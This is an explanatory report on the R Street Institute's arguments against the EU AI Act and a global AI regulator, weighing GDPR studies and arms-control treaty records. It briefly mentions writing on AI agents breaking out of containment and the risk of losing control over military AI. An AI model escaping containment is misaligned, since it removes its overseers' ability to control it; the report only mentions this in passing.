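# The R Street Institute on the EU AI Act and Global AI Governance

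## R Street, its principles and the proposals it opposes

The R Street Institute is a free-market think tank in Washington, D.C. Its staff write about insurance, energy, criminal justice, elections and technology, and since 2022 a great deal about artificial intelligence. They believe people should be free to build and release AI systems without government permission. On that basis, they argue that the United States should not copy the European Union's AI Act, that a global AI regulator would be unwise and unworkable, and that American policy should keep the country ahead of China.

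### The institute and its authors

Former employees of the Heartland Institute, an older free-market group, founded R Street on 1 June 2012, according to the R Street Institute's *About R Street* page. The Chronicle of Philanthropy, in *Eli Lehrer* (2025), reported that Lehrer, then head of Heartland's finance and insurance programme, left with his entire unit after Heartland ran a billboard linking climate activists to the Unabomber, an American mail bomber. Lehrer is still R Street's president. The R Street Institute describes itself as centre-right on its *Employment* page, though it also works with environmental charities such as Friends of the Earth.

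R Street began with five employees and $700,000 in annual revenue. The Chronicle reported that by 2025 R Street had about 80 staff and around $15 million a year, roughly half from foundations and half from corporations. Tax filings on ProPublica's *R Street Institute* page show revenue of $15.1 million and spending of $14.5 million in 2024. R Street's website links to its filings back to 2012 but names no donors, and American law does not require a charity of its kind to publish their names.

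Some donors disclose their side of it. The Hewlett Foundation's *R Street Institute* page lists a two-year grant of $1.25 million for general support, awarded in March 2024, which works out at about 4 per cent of R Street's annual revenue. Google (2025) includes R Street among the groups that receive the most substantial contributions from its American policy team, without giving amounts. Google builds AI models that the AI Act covers, so it has a stake in the arguments that follow. (Its list also runs to hundreds of names, the left-leaning Center for American Progress among them, so a place on it is weak evidence about what a group will argue.)

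R Street accepts no government funding, with one disclosed exception. Lehrer (2020) explained that the institute had taken a potentially forgivable federal loan under the pandemic's Paycheck Protection Program and had promised its staff no layoffs that year. R Street's leadership concedes in the *Impact Report 2025* that no research organisation is entirely free from outside influence. The safeguards it cites are that scholars drive the research agenda and that a formal process governs which coalitions and bills the institute endorses.

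Adam Thierer does most of R Street's AI work. According to the R Street Institute's *Adam Thierer* page, he joined in 2022 after 12 years at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, and had earlier worked at the Cato Institute and the Heritage Foundation. He testifies regularly before Congress and state legislatures. In 2025, Congress debated a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. R Street says it originated the idea and testified on it four times that year.

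Mark Dalton leads R Street's technology and cybersecurity work. He came from the US Navy's undersea warfare centre, where he was chief engineer for cybersecurity and then head of strategic planning, according to the R Street Institute's *Mark Dalton* page. Nicholas Thielman handles relations with federal policymakers and contributes research on trade and technology. He was previously a research associate at Cato, according to the R Street Institute's *Nicholas Thielman* page. The publications listed on the R Street Institute's *AI Security* page show how far the subject has shifted since Thierer's early studies. Dalton and Thielman wrote together in March 2026 about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and by October Dalton was writing about AI agents breaking out of containment and the unintended consequences of export controls.

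### Permission first, or remedies afterwards

Thierer's argument is about who bears the burden of proof for a new technology, and when. Under the precautionary principle, a technology stays restricted until its developers have shown it to be safe enough. Under permissionless innovation, people may build and release new technology without prior approval, and the law deals with harms as they appear. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, Thierer (2023) described precaution as treating a new algorithm as guilty until proven innocent, and permissionless innovation as the reverse. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he called precaution the "mother, may I" approach.

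Under a precautionary rule, a start-up with a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants must first produce evidence, such as a trial on several thousand past applications showing that the tool does not mark down women or older candidates. Employers cannot use the tool until the company certifies the result itself or a regulator approves it. Under permissionless innovation, the company can start selling the tool as soon as it is ready. If the tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men, applicants can sue under existing discrimination law, which binds employers whether a recruiter or a program does the sorting.

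Precaution can mistakenly keep a good hiring tool off the market, and nobody sees the hires that would have followed. Permissionless innovation is more likely to err by letting a bad tool screen applicants for months before anyone notices, and rejected applicants rarely learn why they were turned down.

Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, puts the most emphasis on the hidden harms of restricting new technology, which he lists as lost products, higher prices, slower growth and fewer jobs. He also argues that developers learn what is dangerous, and how to fix it, largely by trying things, so rules that prevent experimentation keep them from learning this. He says American regulation did this in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation.

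The ideas behind R Street's AI work predate ChatGPT and were first developed elsewhere. The Cato Institute's *Adam D. Thierer* page dates his book *Permissionless Innovation* to 2014, when he was at Mercatus. Thierer's running list of his AI writing includes a September 2014 attack on the idea of a federal robotics commission and a co-written 2017 Mercatus paper on AI and public policy. When chatbots put AI on the political agenda in 2023, he already had a doctrine to apply. R Street published *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, its study 281, that March. In *What Policy Vision for Artificial Intelligence*, Thierer (2023) presented it as the first of three reports on whether AI safety is possible without "innovation-crushing top-down mandates" and large new bureaucracies.

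Study 283, *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (Thierer, 2023), followed in April and set out the alternative. Thierer argued that the goal should be to reduce risk, since eliminating it is unrealistic. He proposed professional codes of ethics, audits and impact assessments, most of which fall under soft law, meaning standards and norms that no court or regulator directly enforces. In testimony to a House committee, Thierer (2024) pointed to a historical precedent, crediting American policy with letting digital technologies be "born free" and dealing with concerns later through flexible responses.

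The rule is a default, and Thierer allows exceptions. In the study on existential risks, he accepts that precaution may be necessary for pervasive automated policing with facial recognition, and that some precaution may be needed for autonomous weapons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that trial and error cannot be the approach to risks that threaten human existence, because nobody would survive an error to learn from it. Thierer replies that this does not automatically make precaution the right default, since stopping technological development everywhere is unrealistic and would itself be catastrophic.

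The Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* summarises the work of other critics, scholars who regard innovation versus regulation as a false choice and want policymakers to use the language of precaution to express more graded positions. The EU's law is a useful case because it fits neither default neatly.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 as Regulation 2024/1689. It applies to companies outside the EU if they sell AI systems there or if people there use what their systems produce. Most of its requirements depend on what a system is for, but the largest general-purpose models have separate rules.

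Article 5 prohibits a short list of uses outright. Among them are social scoring, manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, the untargeted scraping of face images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions. (That is close to Thierer's own example of where precaution may be necessary.)

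High-risk systems carry the heaviest paperwork. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, where that product needs an outside safety check. It is also high-risk if it serves a listed sensitive purpose in areas such as education, credit, policing, migration or hiring, unless it plays only a minor part in the decision. The start-up's applicant-ranking tool is squarely in this class, since the list names software that filters job applications and evaluates candidates. Before selling it, the company would have to:

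- set up a process for finding and reducing risks over the tool's whole life;
- examine its training data for bias;
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs;
- design the tool so that a person can oversee it and override it;
- test its accuracy and security, assess its conformity with all these rules, and register it in an EU database.

For a hiring tool, the company carries out that conformity assessment itself, without a regulator's approval. Whether this counts as the precautionary principle depends on which of Thierer's descriptions one uses. In the existential-risks study, he describes the principle as restricting innovation until a regulatory authority has approved it, and the hiring rules do not go that far. A few lines later, he quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski on regimes in which developers must "self-certify or seek regulatory approval", a description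 that fits the hiring rules well. The start-up does not face these duties yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment, postponed them.

The transparency duties are lighter. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, with allowances for art and satire.

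The last part concerns general-purpose models, which underlie chatbots and many other products. Their providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source providers are exempt from some of these duties. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The provider must then notify the European Commission, and may argue that its model does not pose such a risk. If the argument fails, the provider must evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission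 can also designate a model below the threshold.

Fines run up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited uses, and up to €15 million or 3 per cent for most other breaches. Thierer's concern extends beyond firms that sell in Europe. In his 2025 House testimony, *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, he warned of pressure from both excessive state laws at home and the Brussels Effect, the spread of EU rules beyond Europe.

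### A global agency and a pause

The second proposal R Street opposes is an international body for AI, usually modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA, which opened in Vienna in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material into bombs. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agree to declare their nuclear material and let the agency verify it. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find on site, install cameras and seals, and take samples. If a country cheats, the agency can report it to the United Nations Security Council but cannot force it to comply.

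Academics had floated an international AI organisation by 2018, and the idea moved into the mainstream in 2023. In March of that year Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the issues AI raises probably need a global regulatory body. In April Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, called in *The Economist* for an International Agency for AI, a neutral non-profit in which governments, companies and academics would work out technical and policy solutions together. Altman and two OpenAI colleagues went further in May, writing that the world would likely end up needing something like an IAEA for superintelligence, with power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment above some threshold of capability or computing power. In his existential-risks study, published in June as number 291, Thierer rejects control through a global regulatory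 authority as "both unwise and unlikely to work", though he grants that treaties on the IAEA model might limit the trade in killer robots.

The other international proposal would limit the development of AI directly. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the labs would not stop quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, went further in *Time* a week later. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with states willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. (Thierer's study adds "potentially even with nuclear weapons", which overstates it. Yudkowsky wrote that states should accept some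 risk of a nuclear exchange to enforce the halt, and did not propose nuclear strikes.)

The open letter set its limit at a level of capability, but Thierer reads it as a proposal about compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. That reading seems right for enforcement, because nobody can measure how powerful a model is before it exists, but an inspector can, at least in principle, count the chips in a data centre. Thierer calls pauses of this sort futile because governments will not give up a capability that their adversaries are building. The US government already uses export controls to restrict who may buy the most advanced chips, but it does so to stay ahead of China, not to slow everyone down.

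R Street supports these positions with three kinds of evidence. It argues against the AI Act by comparing Europe's technology sector with America's, and against a global regulator by citing the record of arms-control treaties, particularly the states that signed and then cheated. Its arguments on compute and China rely on facts about the chip trade and how good Chinese models have become.

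## The case against the EU AI Act: evidence from comparing Europe with the United States

Thierer set out the comparison most fully before two House subcommittees in 2025. In May, Thierer told members of the Energy and Commerce Committee that Europe had "decimated its digital technology sector with over-regulation" and that America should not follow it. The argument has four steps:

1. In the 1990s, Congress and the Clinton administration left the internet largely free of special rules.
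2. A huge digital industry followed. In 2022 it accounted for over $4 trillion of gross output, $1.3 trillion in pay and 8.9 million jobs.
3. Europe regulated its digital companies heavily and fell behind.
4. AI is the next technology of this kind, so importing Europe's model would cost America its lead.

The history of the 1990s holds up reasonably well. In September, Thierer (2025) gave a Judiciary subcommittee some of the details. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 barred states from prohibiting telecoms services, and a White House framework of 1997 promoted a national approach to online commerce. A year later the Internet Tax Freedom Act stopped states and cities from singling out the internet for tax. (Gross output is a generous measure, because it counts what firms sell to one another as well as what they sell to final customers. But nobody doubts that the industry is enormous.)

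### The Brussels Effect and the Sacramento Effect

The Brussels Effect works partly through business decisions. A company that sells worldwide may find it cheaper to build one product to the strictest rules than to maintain several versions, so a customer in Ohio gets a product built to EU rules. Lawmakers elsewhere may also copy the EU's text.

Thierer's "Sacramento Effect" is the same mechanism inside the United States, with California's capital in place of Brussels. If the start-up with the applicant-ranking tool needs its Californian customers, it will probably follow California's rules everywhere, and people in the other 49 states will live under a law they had no vote on. Thierer argued in September that this ruins the usual defence of state laws as experiments, because no state can test a lighter rule if companies already follow the strictest one.

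Thierer sees many state bills as a way of bringing European-style law to the United States because they share the AI Act's method. They regulate before any harm has occurred, single out "high risk" systems, and require audits or impact assessments. He calls the European philosophy "regulate-first" and the American one "try-first". Colorado's 2024 law, a leading example, put duties on companies that develop or use high-risk systems in decisions about such things as jobs and loans. Like the AI Act, it would have covered the start-up's tool. Governor Jared Polis signed it while warning that it would "create a complex compliance regime", and by September 2025 the legislature had voted to delay it. Thierer wanted Congress to block such laws, either through a moratorium or by overriding them directly.

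Colorado's law does resemble the EU's, but the 1,000-plus AI bills that Thierer counted in the first months of 2025 cannot all resemble it. He said only that many of them take a top-down approach. Foreign legislatures have also been slower to copy Brussels than the theory suggests. *European Union AI regulation is both model and warning for U.S. lawmakers*, a news report that R Street posted on the May hearing, said that Canada, Brazil and Peru were working on similar laws, while Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Singapore and Japan had taken a less restrictive approach.

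The Act also binds American companies directly, and Nagrath notes in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (2026) that they are the EU's leading suppliers of AI. Nagrath writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that shares R Street's worry about losing ground to China, and thinks the compliance costs and possible fines could deter American investment in AI. Those costs would remain even if Congress overrode every state AI law.

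### Why Europe fell behind

Almost nobody disputes that Europe is behind in technology. Only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies are European, according to *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), by the Spanish economic research foundation Funcas. The dispute is about the cause, and Thierer's testimony offers little evidence that it is regulation. His September statement cites two Wall Street Journal articles for the claim that regulation "devastated" Europe's digital economy. In May he cited an opinion piece of his own and a 2022 magazine feature called "The Biggest Loser".

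Europe differs from the United States in many ways besides its digital rules, and several of those differences would produce the same result. One is the amount of venture capital. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, put annual venture investment over the past decade at 0.2 per cent of GDP in the EU and 0.7 per cent in the United States. They count 137 American venture funds larger than $1 billion, and 11 in the EU.

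A European start-up also outgrows its home market sooner. A French company that expands into Germany and Poland has to deal with two more languages, tax systems and sets of employment laws, while a Texan one can sell to the whole country more or less at once. Bankruptcy law matters because most start-ups fail. An American who files for personal bankruptcy can often shed the debts within months, whereas EU law only requires member states to give failed entrepreneurs a way to clear their debts within three years. Many of Europe's engineers also move to California, where the pay is better. On AI specifically, the German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* finds that structural barriers extend beyond regulation to the whole chain of inputs, including infrastructure, data and investment.

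Nobody can simply subtract the effects of these causes, because they interact with regulation. For example, investors may put less money into Europe partly because of its rules. Nobody can tell which difference did the damage by comparing only two economies that differ in at least five ways. China also complicates Thierer's argument. Its government controls the internet far more tightly than the EU does, and giant digital companies still grew there, although it also kept American rivals out.

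The AI Act is also too recent to have caused Europe's lag behind the United States. Amazon, Google and Facebook dominated their markets years before the Commission proposed the Act in 2021. When Thierer testified in May 2025, little of the Act applied beyond the prohibitions, which had taken effect that February. The duties for general-purpose models began in August, and in September those for high-risk systems were still about a year away.

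Thierer could fairly reply that his target is the whole European approach, and that the Act is only its latest product. The EU adopted a data-protection directive in 1995, before Google existed. It added rules on electronic privacy in 2002, and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Not all European rules were strict in those years. The e-Commerce Directive of 2000 shielded websites from liability for illegal posts they did not know about, which is fairly close to the American approach. Still, two decades is long enough for regulation to have had effects, and economists have measured some of them with much better methods than comparing two totals.

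### What the GDPR did to apps and venture capital

The GDPR applies to companies that process the personal data of people in the EU, wherever they are based. It gives people rights to see, correct and erase their data, and regulators can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but around 600,000 left in the second quarter of 2018, when the GDPR took effect. About a third of all available apps disappeared within a few quarters, and the number of new apps entering the store fell by 47.2 per cent.

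The apps that left had only about 3.3 per cent of total usage, so not many people can have missed them. The new apps that never appeared probably mattered more. Developers are bad at predicting which app will succeed, so when they launch fewer apps, fewer succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent. Using a model of demand, the economists estimate that, in the long run, consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

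The study has no control group, a weakness that Janßen and colleagues acknowledge. It compares the market before and after the law, so its results could also reflect other changes around 2018. They looked for apps that the law should not have affected but found none. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1 per cent of apps from EU developers left the store. For developers in six countries outside the EU (Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan), the figure ranged from 37.7 to 50 per cent. The entry of new apps had also begun to fall in mid-2017, most of a year before the law took effect.

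Their explanation is that the law reached developers far outside Europe, and that developers everywhere anticipated it. They also report that 29.7 per cent of apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to a phone's location or contacts, left within one quarter, compared with 15.6 per cent of those that asked for none. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs.

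That is fairly convincing evidence that the GDPR removed apps. It is much weaker support for Thierer's conclusion, because the law drove out Indian and Israeli apps at about the same rate as German ones, so it does not explain why Germany falls behind. The law also achieved some of what lawmakers wanted. The share of new apps asking for a sensitive permission fell from roughly 50 per cent before the law to about 44 per cent afterwards, though part of that fall continued an earlier trend.

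Jia and colleagues do have a control group, the United States. They collected data on venture deals there and in 24 EU countries (counting Britain) from 2014 to 2019, and used a method called difference-in-differences. They subtracted the change in American deals after May 2018 from the change in European deals over the same months, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both places equally. European and American deals had moved in parallel before then, as the method requires.

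After the law took effect, the number of European deals led by American investors fell by 20.63 per cent relative to deals in American companies, and the money invested in them fell by 13.15 per cent. Among European investors, the falls were 12.98 and 4.50 per cent, neither statistically significant. The falls were largest for new companies and those that depended on data. American investors also became more willing to join European deals led by European investors, which made up part of the loss.

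Comparing Europe with the United States may double-count some lost deals. If an American fund moves a deal from Berlin to Boston, the gap widens by two deals, although Europe has lost only one. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), an earlier paper by three of the same economists, somewhat eases this concern because it found that European deals also fell relative to the rest of the world.

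This is the best evidence for R Street's view of European regulation, but the effect is small compared with the gap it is supposed to explain. Even if the GDPR had cut all European venture investment by 13.15 per cent, rather than only the deals Americans led, reversing the cut would raise Europe's figure from 0.2 to about 0.23 per cent of GDP, compared with America's 0.7 per cent. The long-run effect could be larger, because a start-up that missed out on funding in 2018 might have been a big company by now, but the data end in 2019, too early to measure this.

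Evidence on the AI Act itself is much weaker. An opinion piece from the FII Institute (2026), a Riyadh-based foundation, cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms. Nearly 60 per cent of developers in the EU and UK reported delayed launches, and a third had removed features to comply with regulation. Britain has no AI Act, so a figure that combines the two is of little use for judging the Act's effects.

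### Europe changes course

European leaders had accepted part of this criticism before Thierer testified. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on competitiveness that the Commission had requested. Draghi blamed Europe's underdeveloped venture capital and the regulatory burden that young technology companies face. Thierer does not cite the report in either statement, although it would have supported his argument better than the newspaper articles.

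For a decade, the EU had believed that a comprehensive and stable set of digital rules would itself encourage growth, according to MacCarthy and Propp (2025) in *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation*. On 19 November 2025, the Commission changed course and proposed two laws to cut compliance costs. Bruegel's *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2026) describes the proposals as a response to calls for faster productivity growth. One would amend the EU's data and privacy rules. The other, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and became Regulation 2026/1744. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, according to Perugini in *Europe's regulatory double bind*. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

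Companies that sell systems for the Act's listed sensitive uses, including the hiring tool, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. Those whose systems are part of regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also simplifies smaller organisations' duties and, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains, further restricts some harmful uses. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent.

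R Street can fairly claim some vindication, since the EU has accepted that its rules can damage competitiveness and has postponed the high-risk duties. But the delay was partly practical, because Parliament wanted time to prepare guidance and technical standards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. The main high-risk duties will still take effect. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who agrees that the Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*.

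The retreat also does not prove Thierer's economic argument. Legislators can loosen a rule because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that it is costly, or because somebody has lobbied them. The EU has not become a "try-first" regulator either. In *The EU's Tech Regulation Paradox is Getting Harder to Ignore*, Scott (2026) reports a speech in which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the Commission's simplification proposals were saving about €17 billion a year in administrative costs, and minutes later announced a new EU Kids Act.

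### The defence of the Act, and the American alternative

Liberties, a European civil-rights organisation that defends the Act, objects that the delay covers AI used in hospitals, hiring, welfare and border control. It says the Omnibus serves industry and the US government at the expense of people's rights. Remedies after the fact can fail people who lose a benefit for the same reason they can fail rejected job applicants. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a risk-scoring system that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. Officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, and years passed before the scandal brought down the government in January 2021. The logs and documentation required by the AI Act make it more likely that someone will notice such errors early. They would also give courts evidence to examine, which would help the lawsuits that Thierer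 prefers to rules set in advance.

The other part of the defence is legal certainty. Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, argues that companies invest where they can understand the rules and predict how regulators will enforce them, so good regulation is a precondition of competitiveness. A single EU law also prevents 27 separate national ones. Thierer, who complains about a "patchwork" of state laws, similarly wants Congress to set a single rulebook, but a light one.

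The Act has so far provided little certainty. The Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems to count as high-risk, but the FII Institute cites a study in which nearly a third of Europe's AI start-ups thought the high-risk rules covered them. It is unclear whether the delay helps, since Funcas reports that many companies welcomed the extra time while others worried about the wait for final standards.

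Thierer's exception for facial-recognition policing means that R Street and the EU agree on at least one use where waiting for harm can be a mistake. The Act bans most live use by police and treats other remote biometric identification as high-risk. R Street and the EU disagree about how many uses deserve such treatment and how binding it should be, since Thierer argued in 2023 that even where precaution is warranted, soft law may be the only option. The Omnibus has also loosened this part of the Act, giving police who run facial recognition on recorded footage the same extra 16 months to comply as companies that sell hiring tools.

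*A question of style?* (Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein, 2026) compares how the EU and the United States make and enforce rules, but does not assess the economic results. Many of its findings support Thierer's argument. It finds that the EU tried to anticipate the risks of AI and wrote comprehensive rules that are hard to adapt, whereas American legislators act when a specific risk is clearly present and learn as they go. In the University of Exeter's *EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns*, Trein says that adjusting the European rules in response to evidence has proved harder than repealing parts of them.

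But Harcourt and colleagues also conclude that the American approach is more stringent in practice, because its rules are easier to enforce. Radaelli gives deepfakes, election integrity, content labelling and individual rights as examples. The binding rules they mean are largely state laws, since federal AI policy has been mostly voluntary. They value the states because one can try a rule and others can copy it. Thierer says a few large states make this kind of experiment impossible. He would leave states free to legislate on AI in elections, schools and policing, but he wants Congress to override their rules on frontier models and their requirements for bias audits. If Congress did so, it would remove some of the binding law behind Harcourt and colleagues' favourable assessment of the American system.

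## The case against a global AI regulator: evidence from arms-control treaties

Congress can override a Californian AI law, but nobody can override a Chinese one. Rules that bind every country therefore depend on governments agreeing to them and then keeping their word. In R Street's study 291, Thierer argues that governments would do neither. He makes four claims:

1. Rivals will not bind themselves, which is also why he calls a pause futile.
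2. States that sign treaties often break them.
3. Enforcing a worldwide ban would require mass surveillance.
4. Restraint can replace one danger with another, since a country that holds back may end up at the mercy of one that did not.

Much of the evidence for the first claim comes from the debate over lethal autonomous weapons. Russia has said it will not comply with a ban. The United States prefers a code of conduct, and Australia, Israel and Britain also oppose a ban. Thierer compares this with the 1997 treaty against landmines, which more than 30 countries refused to sign, including the United States, China, Russia, India and both Koreas. Governments were also paying for more computing power while campaigners asked them to limit it. Britain, for example, was advertising a £900 million plan for AI computing, including a new supercomputer, in the month of the Future of Life Institute's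 pause letter.

For the fourth claim, he quotes the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress chartered. The commission warned in 2021 that defending without AI against adversaries who use it would be "an invitation to disaster".

### The treaties that failed

Thierer's clearest case of cheating is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and immediately began developing biological weapons in secret, on a massive scale. South Africa and Iraq ignored it too. But the convention has no inspectors, and Thierer himself notes that it lacks any real enforcement mechanism. The Soviet programme shows how little a promise is worth when nobody can check it. That is a reason to give an AI agency inspectors, and not much of a reason to expect the inspectors to fail. (In Brookings' *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a webinar that September, Thierer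 said the Soviets had gone home and built chemical weapons, and he listed Israel among the cheats. The convention covers biological weapons, and Israel never signed it.)

North Korea's nuclear program did face international inspection. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and by 1992 the IAEA's samples had shown that its account of its plutonium was false. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Thierer cites the exit, the nine major sanctions resolutions from 2006 onward, and the absurdity of North Korea taking its turn in 2022 as head of the UN's Conference on Disarmament. This case is more damaging to the idea of an AI agency than the Soviet one because inspectors detected the cheating a decade before North Korea left the treaty, and other governments still could not stop it.

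The Libyan case is weak evidence against a global AI regulator. Early in 2023 the IAEA reported that ten drums holding about 2.5 tons of natural uranium had gone missing, and Thierer asks how anyone could control algorithms if physical materials are this hard to control. But inspectors noticed the loss, and forces in eastern Libya said within days that they had found the drums a few kilometres away, three months before the study came out.

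Thierer expects governments to turn to sabotage when treaties fail. He cites Stuxnet, a computer virus probably built by the United States and Israel, which damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment plant. He worries that such attacks could escalate, with good reason, since both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. This history counts against relying on treaties, but it also shows how bad the alternatives can be.

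These cases are all failures, so they cannot show how often treaties fail. Thierer does report one large success, the fall in the world's nuclear weapons from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000 by the time he wrote. He credits international efforts but adds that nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to them and how much to the enormous cost of making such weapons. The doubt is fair. Cost helps explain why few countries ever built a bomb, but it is a poor explanation for this fall because Washington and Moscow had already paid for the warheads they took apart.

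The end of the Cold War is a better rival explanation, although some treaties plainly had effects of their own. Under a 1987 agreement, the two superpowers destroyed 2,692 missiles while each side's inspectors watched the other. In July 2023, a month after Thierer's study appeared, the United States destroyed the last chemical weapons declared by any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors verified that too. But Syria joined the convention in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. The convention also lets members demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that nobody has ever conducted one.

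Events since 2023 have strengthened Thierer's case. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. (Thierer wrote in 2023 that Russia had dropped out, but it had formally only suspended its participation and said it would respect the limits.) Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined, and they feared it too much to stay bound by a ban it had not accepted. They gave notice and left openly, so their departure supports Thierer's first claim but not his second.

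### Checking that rivals comply

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, which Thierer cites in a footnote, Baker (2023) expects AI inspectors to face much the same problems as nuclear inspectors. They would have to check companies as well as governments, count equipment with civilian uses across a whole country, and catch well-funded cheats without exposing legitimate secrets. Baker also thinks governments are less likely to accept burdensome inspections for AI, because they care less about AI security than about nuclear weapons. This supports Thierer's case, but governments' priorities could change as the risks become more pressing. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, checking compliance with rules on large-scale AI training would be about as hard as what nuclear inspectors have already managed.

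In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that many of the ideal technical tools for verification are not yet feasible, but that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for them. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed that the United States and China lead a group of countries in capping the size of training runs and limiting the riskiest research, the kind of control that Thierer rejects.

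Inspections address Thierer's second claim better than his first. Scher and Thiergart's optimism depends on "significant political will", which Thierer says is missing. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said at Brookings that AI developers face a collective action problem. They would all like to move more carefully, but any developer that slows down alone loses ground to the others. Nuclear stockpiles grew for the same reason, though nobody wanted enormous arsenals.

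Thierer describes the race in almost the same way as Hendrycks, but he takes it as proof that nobody will stop rather than as the reason to negotiate. No country will hold back alone, but several might hold back together if each could see that the others had. Hendrycks accepted that any deal must suit governments that do not fully trust one another. He expected it to cover only dangers that threaten everyone, such as engineered pandemics, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control over military AI. He thought smaller risks would be fairly difficult to coordinate on.

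Thierer had said earlier in the discussion that he would not constrain America based on trust in China. This is a good objection to an agreement without inspections, but inspections would weaken it, because the superpowers invented them for dealing with countries they did not trust.

### Bostrom and the surveillance objection

The third claim is mainly a reply to Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" of 2019. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn no black ball, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. A nuclear bomb that anyone could build at home would be one. If such a ball is in the urn, ordinary policing will not save anybody, because it takes only one person to use it. Thierer lists five kinds of control that Bostrom considers:

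- stop dangerous information from spreading;
- restrict access to the necessary materials and equipment;
- deter wrongdoers by making it likelier that they get caught;
- take more care and assess risks better;
- set up surveillance and enforcement that can interrupt an attempt in progress.

Thierer concentrates on the last. He doubts that the UN could persuade every government to allow real-time monitoring of its scientists, and asks who would pay for the system and run it. It would miss some places, and rogue actors would ignore it. Since good and bad robots use largely the same science, inspectors would have to watch everyone, and researchers might abandon useful work for fear of losing their trade secrets. Worst of all, a state able to watch everybody could become a global tyranny, which he regards as an existential risk in itself.

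These are serious objections to watching everyone, and Bostrom admits that the dangers are large. His argument is also more conditional than Thierer suggests. He offers the hypothesis as a way to weigh the risks and benefits of surveillance and doesn't claim to know that the urn contains a black ball. Thierer is more open to three of the other controls (restricted materials, deterrence and more care), which he thinks might work for killer robots.

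But a global AI regulator might not have to watch everyone. Altman's proposal and the later ones from Scher and colleagues concern very large training runs, which need data centres full of specialised chips. Inspectors of those data centres would have no reason to read people's email. The surveillance objection therefore depends on whether anyone can track computing power. If people could train a dangerous model on ordinary computers, inspecting data centres would miss it, and governments would again face Bostrom's choice between catastrophe and surveillance.

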